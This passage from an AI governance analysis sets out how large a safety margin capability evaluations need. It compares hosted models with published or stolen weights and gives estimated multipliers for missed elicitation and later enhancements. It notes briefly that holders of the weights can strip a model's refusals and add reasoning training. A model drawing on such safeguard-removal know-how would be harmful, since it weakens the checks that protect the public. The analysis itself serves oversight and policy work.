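Weights outside the developer's control need a larger margin, mainly because the developer can't withdraw the model after a later test. Lifland and colleagues consider the relevant comparison to be a model from one year combined with the enhancements of all later years. Two years at their rates of 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year give a factor of 16 to 1,600. Multiplying by 3 for missed elicitation gives a margin of about 50 to 5,000, before any allowance for extra inference.

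| | Hosted, retested after six months | Weights available for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Missed elicitation | 3 | 3 |
| New methods | 2 to 6.3 | 16 to 1,600 |
| Margin without extra inference | 6 to 19 | 50 to 5,000 |

The upper end is probably too high, because an old model is likely to show diminishing returns. But people with the weights have options that customers lack. They can remove the model's refusals, train it to reason, and use as much inference as their hardware allows. METR thought that full access to GPT-4's weights might give substantially stronger results than OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

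Many people can work on a published model, and some publish what they find, so the developer can follow progress it can no longer stop. A thief, however, may be a single well-funded group that publishes nothing. A developer with weak security should not rely on the smaller margin for hosted models, because the larger margin would apply as soon as its weights were stolen. It could set two thresholds on the same test, with a lower score that triggers stronger security or withholding the weights and a higher score that triggers restrictions on what customers can do.

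Governments could also try to limit the enhancements themselves. Ruiloba Portilla describes a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training runs above 10<sup>23</sup>. The second limit would stop large-scale reasoning training of a published model, but not most of the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey, which took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 1 per cent is 10<sup>23</sup>, the limit on post-training. Scaffolds and longer answers need no training, so the margin for published weights would still have to cover them.
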